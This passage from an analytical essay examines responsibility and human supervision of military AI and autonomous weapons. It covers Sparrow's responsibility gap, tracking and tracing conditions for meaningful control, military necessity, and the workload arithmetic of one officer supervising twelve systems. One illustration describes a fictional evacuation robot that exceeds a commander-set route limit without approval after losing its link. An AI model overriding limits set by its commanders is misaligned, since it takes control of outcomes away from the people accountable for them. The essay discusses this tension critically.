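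The comparison also reveals a weakness in his argument. People do blame a commander who sends children into battle, even for killings the commander did not specifically order, because such killings are a likely result. Similarly, an officer who releases a poorly tested weapon near civilians is reckless and can be held responsible for the deaths. A gap in responsibility remains only where everybody took proper care and the machine still did something nobody could have foreseen.

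Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. Whether an autonomous weapon does this depends on how often it fails in ways that careful people could not foresee, and good testing can provide evidence about that. He insists that a machine's autonomy involves more than unpredictability, but admits he cannot fully explain what else it involves. His argument is therefore strongest against weapons that learn in the field and weaker against a well-tested weapon with a narrow task.

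Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that make commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when a ship runs aground. Such rules would ensure that somebody is legally responsible, but that person might be an officer who could not have prevented a death. Sparrow anticipates this problem, arguing that holding an officer responsible for a machine's choice would be unjust to the officer, while holding nobody responsible for the killing would be unjust to the victims.

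### What a supervisor needs in order to be in control

Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the gap in the short to medium term. But he gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer merges radar and other data into moving icons, each marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, as many Finnish officers asked, but if the computer marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the pilot may fire on it because he has no independent way to check.

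Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what more a human needs. Meaningful human control is the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Many governments and campaigners support this principle but don't agree on what it requires. The paper starts from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if they decided on it in a way that responds to reasons and is their own. A drug that overrides someone's judgement stops them from responding to reasons, while brainwashing leaves them with a way of deciding that isn't their own.

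Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the means by which people decide and act. This view gives them two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts behind them. If a commander wants to spare children, the weapon must reliably hold fire when children are present, even as circumstances vary. One example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A weapon that used a similarly irrelevant feature to recognise tanks could pass every test at home and still attack tractors when deployed abroad.

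*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then meets both requirements, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

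A supervisor does not automatically satisfy either condition. The Patriot director whose order led to the loss of an American F-18 in 2003 had authority over the launchers but misunderstood what readying them would do. Even the West Point cadets, who judged one aircraft at a time, sometimes followed an algorithm's wrong advice. The premise that a supervisor has enough control therefore holds only when the supervisor has a suitable system, understands it well and has a real chance to intervene.

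Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct either. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians to carry out an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly guilty. They add that tracing can prevent harm, since people who understand a system and know they will answer for it are able and motivated to act early. Even so, being able to hold someone responsible is not enough for an officer whose main concern is to protect civilians.

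### Whether the decision to deploy is enough

Turunen and Keinonen point out that a commander always decides whether to use an AI system, which challenges the claim that only a supervisor has enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a more detailed version of this argument by Roorda. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will release an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that they are clearly at fault if they release it anywhere else.

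Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept part of this. People can be responsible for an outcome they no longer control when it happens, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they earlier chose to drink and drive. So a human does not have to make a fresh decision just before each attack, though some critics of autonomous weapons demand this.

They doubt, however, that current procedures give commanders the necessary understanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists what a general would have to consider before releasing such a weapon:

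- its range, accuracy and explosive power, compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby,
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place,
- whether the mission needs closer supervision than usual,
- whether the staff could switch it off immediately,
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over, and
- how well its human monitors have been trained.

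A general who gets any of these badly wrong may have made a decision without understanding what it was. Commanders who depend on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, and then they fail to meet another requirement, that they understand others may blame them.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) are less worried. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that a series of human decisions always leads up to the release of an autonomous weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They are right about the decisions, but every person in the chain might have had only a partial understanding of the weapon, which is the case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about.

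The deployment argument also undermines the case for a human on the loop. If responsibility requires only that a human decide to release the weapon, it does not require anyone to supervise the weapon afterwards.

The argument is more convincing in a narrower form, which holds that responsibility requires more supervision the more a deployment order leaves undecided. Suppose a captain switches on a ship's gun for ten minutes, and it can fire only at objects approaching faster than any airliner flies. The captain has decided nearly everything that matters in advance, so a supervisor would add little to the captain's responsibility. Now suppose an officer sends a drone to hunt infantry in a town for a day. The officer cannot know in advance who will try to surrender, or whether families will move into a building that was empty in the morning, so either a human or the machine will have to judge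 these things during the mission.

### Military necessity and military advantage

The argument from necessity runs as follows:

1. Adversaries will use AI in war and accept fewer limits on it.
2. AI gives the side that uses it a significant advantage.
3. A country that holds back will therefore lose more lives, or lose the war.
4. A country may do what it must to prevent that.

The conclusion is that armed forces should use AI for demanding tasks. Turunen and Keinonen endorse a strong form of this conclusion, writing that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority". They end their paper with General Douglas MacArthur's remark that in war there is no substitute for victory.

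Military necessity has a narrower meaning in the law of armed conflict. It permits the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, provided that no other rule forbids it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list it among the judgements that the law requires, along with the duties to distinguish combatants from civilians and to use proportionate force. In Sparrow's example of the imagined aircraft, killing prisoners may well give a military advantage by freeing the troops who would have guarded them, but the law forbids it however great that advantage is.

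The Finnish respondents had to assume that there were no legal obstacles, so they had little reason to invoke the legal principle. They meant that Finland needs capable weapons because Russia has them. That is a serious strategic consideration, but it does not make any particular use of those weapons lawful.

"Moral superiority" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean giving up lawful methods that an enemy uses, such as software that drafts attack plans, and a small country has good reason to hesitate over that. It may also mean obeying rules that the enemy breaks. Finland would have to obey those rules even if doing so put it at a military disadvantage, because Russian violations would not release it from its duties to civilians and prisoners.

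The claim about advantage also needs evidence for each system. A rival's buying a weapon shows only that the rival expects it to work, and the rival may be wrong. The best response to an enemy's AI may also be something other than AI, such as jamming or nets against drones, so the enemy's use of AI doesn't show that a country must copy it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it creates a difficulty for officers who want supervision, because its four premises support removing the human if "AI" is replaced with "AI that acts without human approval". In 2007, Sparrow predicted pressure to remove the human. He expected that some kinds of combat, especially in the air, would come to require vital decisions faster than a person could make them. The radio links that supervisors depend on would also be obvious targets. Once one country had weapons that could fight without oversight, every other country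 would have a strong incentive to follow.

Hepworth and colleagues, including Wyatt of the Australian cadet survey, see the same conflict between oversight and speed. They propose changing the human's role to "meaningful human command", in which a commander gives the machine the purpose of a mission, the result to achieve and the risks it may take, then lets it decide how to proceed. Western armies already aim to treat junior officers this way, an approach they call mission command.

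They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier during a battle. It offers the commander three routes, from fast and exposed to slow and hidden. The commander chooses the middle one and tells it to report back if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's request for guidance does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because stopping would endanger the patient. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

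Most officers would probably be glad that the vehicle kept going, because the limit it broke concerned only a few minutes of travel. If an armed vehicle lost its link and exceeded a limit on where it could fire, the commander's later approval could not undo the deaths it had caused. Mission command also relies on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues concede a machine cannot share, although a commander may have confidence in its behaviour.

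Officers can reply that supervision is sometimes a military advantage. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, point out that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. The enemy may also corrupt the data the AI learns from. Suppose a system has learned to find artillery by its supply trucks, and the enemy starts sending empty trucks to a hospital. An analyst who questions why artillery would be there may prevent a strike that would kill patients and waste missiles.

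This reply reconciles necessity with supervision when people catch enough errors to justify the delay. It doesn't work when a missile will arrive before anyone can examine the alert. It also makes supervision depend on results, so an army would have reason to remove the supervisor as soon as the machine did better alone. Officers who think a human should decide on lethal force, even if that means giving up some military advantage, have to argue from responsibility instead and accept that it can outweigh that advantage.

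### Leadership and judgement

Another argument for keeping humans in charge of machines is that war requires commanders to set aims, weigh values and motivate those who fight, and that machines cannot do these things.

Turunen and Keinonen base this view partly on Goldfarb and Lindsay, who divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to infer what is missing, such as working out from a blurred image that a vehicle is probably a tank. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the tank justifies the risk to a nearby farmhouse. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to increase the demand for human judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

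They also divide military command into three tasks. AI is of little help in defining the mission, which includes setting objectives and rules of engagement. It may give some help in managing operations, where prediction and judgement are mixed. It cannot replace the leadership that helps troops understand why they are fighting. How useful it is for a given job depends on the data and on the difficulty of the judgement:

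| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon selects the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The table fits the Finnish officers' enthusiasm for AI in planning and their reluctance to let it command. It also shows that clear instructions are not enough for targeting. A weapon with a precise order to destroy enemy launchers may still kill civilians if it was trained on few examples of camouflaged launchers.

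However, Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning does not always justify a human supervisor. They accept that where people can define in advance exactly when a machine should act, one human judgement can govern many cases. Decisions would then move towards the top of an organisation, where a commander sets the rules and machines apply them. A human would have supplied the values, but nobody would need to watch each action.

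The reason for having a person closer to the action is a further claim, made by Goldfarb and Lindsay, that events in war rarely fit rules written beforehand. They expect even junior personnel to examine an AI's predictions, ask whether the data are reliable and judge how the system can serve the mission. Their claim is persuasive for a patrol in a town whose politics change weekly, but less so for shooting down rockets over open ground.

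People may also judge badly, especially when they are tired and frightened, so a decision's need for human judgement does not show that the people available will exercise it well. Goldfarb and Lindsay mention a large literature on the psychological obstacles to clear political judgement, and strained alliances make agreement even harder. In their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they warn that war may lack the good data and clear judgement on which AI depends.

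Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaur warfare instead, with humans increasingly carrying out a machine's decisions. This might happen partly because computers are good at comparing thousands of possible plans, while searching a ruined building still requires hands and balance. An army could then automate much of its headquarters before its infantry. Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that judgement will become more valuable, armies might still give machines command because machines are fast or because rivals have done so.

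Sparrow does not endorse the outcome he expects. In the Army War College podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, he says that computers will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving relative why a son has died. He wants humans to make the morally difficult decisions, which machines might then carry out. He thinks an order such as "Win this war" would delegate too much. It would leave a machine to work out which losses are acceptable, a judgement Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people.

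Sparrow and Henschke also argue for human command on the grounds that people might not accept a machine's authority, however well it judged or planned. Sparrow doubts that a soldier at a checkpoint would win over the people of an occupied territory by telling them that a computer sent him. Henschke thinks civilians might deeply distrust an invading force whose strategy came from AI, even if the force obeyed the law and had a humanitarian purpose. Both are conjectures, and Henschke allows that familiarity might reduce the distrust.

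If machines come to direct people, the soldiers who receive the orders would have to do the supervising. Henschke suggests training them to recognise when to question an AI's command. He notes that armed forces have successfully taught soldiers the law of war, which he assumes many once thought impossible. This would be a weaker safeguard than a supervisor with full information, since soldiers often cannot see the plan behind an order.

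### One supervisor and twelve systems

Each of these arguments for a supervisor assumes that the person has time to supervise. Hepworth and colleagues write that meaningful human control commonly requires that the operator be able to intervene and that the system allow enough time to understand the information and decide. A unit could easily fail to provide that time.

Suppose one officer supervises twelve systems, each of which proposes an action every two minutes. Together they make 12 / 2 = 6 proposals a minute. If the officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, the work comes to

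6 × 20 = 120 seconds of checking per minute.

Proposals arrive twice as fast as the officer can check them, so half go unchecked even if the officer never pauses. The default determines what happens to that half.

With a human in the loop, each proposal waits by default until the officer answers it, and the officer can clear three a minute. If the systems keep making new proposals while they wait, the backlog grows by three a minute and reaches 180 after an hour, by which time many of the targets will have moved. If each system instead stops until it has an answer, a two-minute cycle takes four minutes, and the unit's twelve systems produce only as much as six would without the delay.

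If a human is on the loop and actions proceed by default, three of the six actions each minute go ahead without anyone examining them, so the human is in practice out of the loop for those three.

Suppose that 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, that errors are spread evenly and that the officer catches every error in the proposals checked. Systems that proceed by default make 360 proposals in an hour, of which 18 are wrong. The officer catches nine of those, and the other nine go ahead. If the systems wait, only the 180 checked proposals can lead to action, and the officer catches all nine errors among them.

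| Default | Checked per hour | Correct actions carried out | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 180 | 171 | 0 |
| Proceed | 180 | 342 | 9 |

Proceeding by default produces 171 more correct actions an hour, but also nine wrong ones. If the systems are shooting down attack drones, waiting could let 171 drones through, and a few wasted shots may be acceptable. If they are attacking people, nine wrongful attacks an hour would be intolerable. The officer's workload is the same in both cases, so an army choosing a default also has to compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of a late one.

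Several changes could reduce the load, but each has a drawback. A second supervisor would raise capacity to exactly 120 seconds a minute, leaving no slack when several proposals arrive together. Cutting each check to 10 seconds would also fit the work into the available time in theory, but the officer would probably miss more errors. The software could select the half of the proposals that most need attention, but the officer would then never see mistakes in proposals the software had rated with high confidence. Giving each officer fewer than six systems is the safest remedy, though it requires more people or fewer machines.

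The officer at the screen cannot fairly be held responsible for the nine wrong actions, because the officer had no time to look at them. Whoever assigned twelve systems to one person and set them to proceed could have done this calculation beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition should lead to that person.
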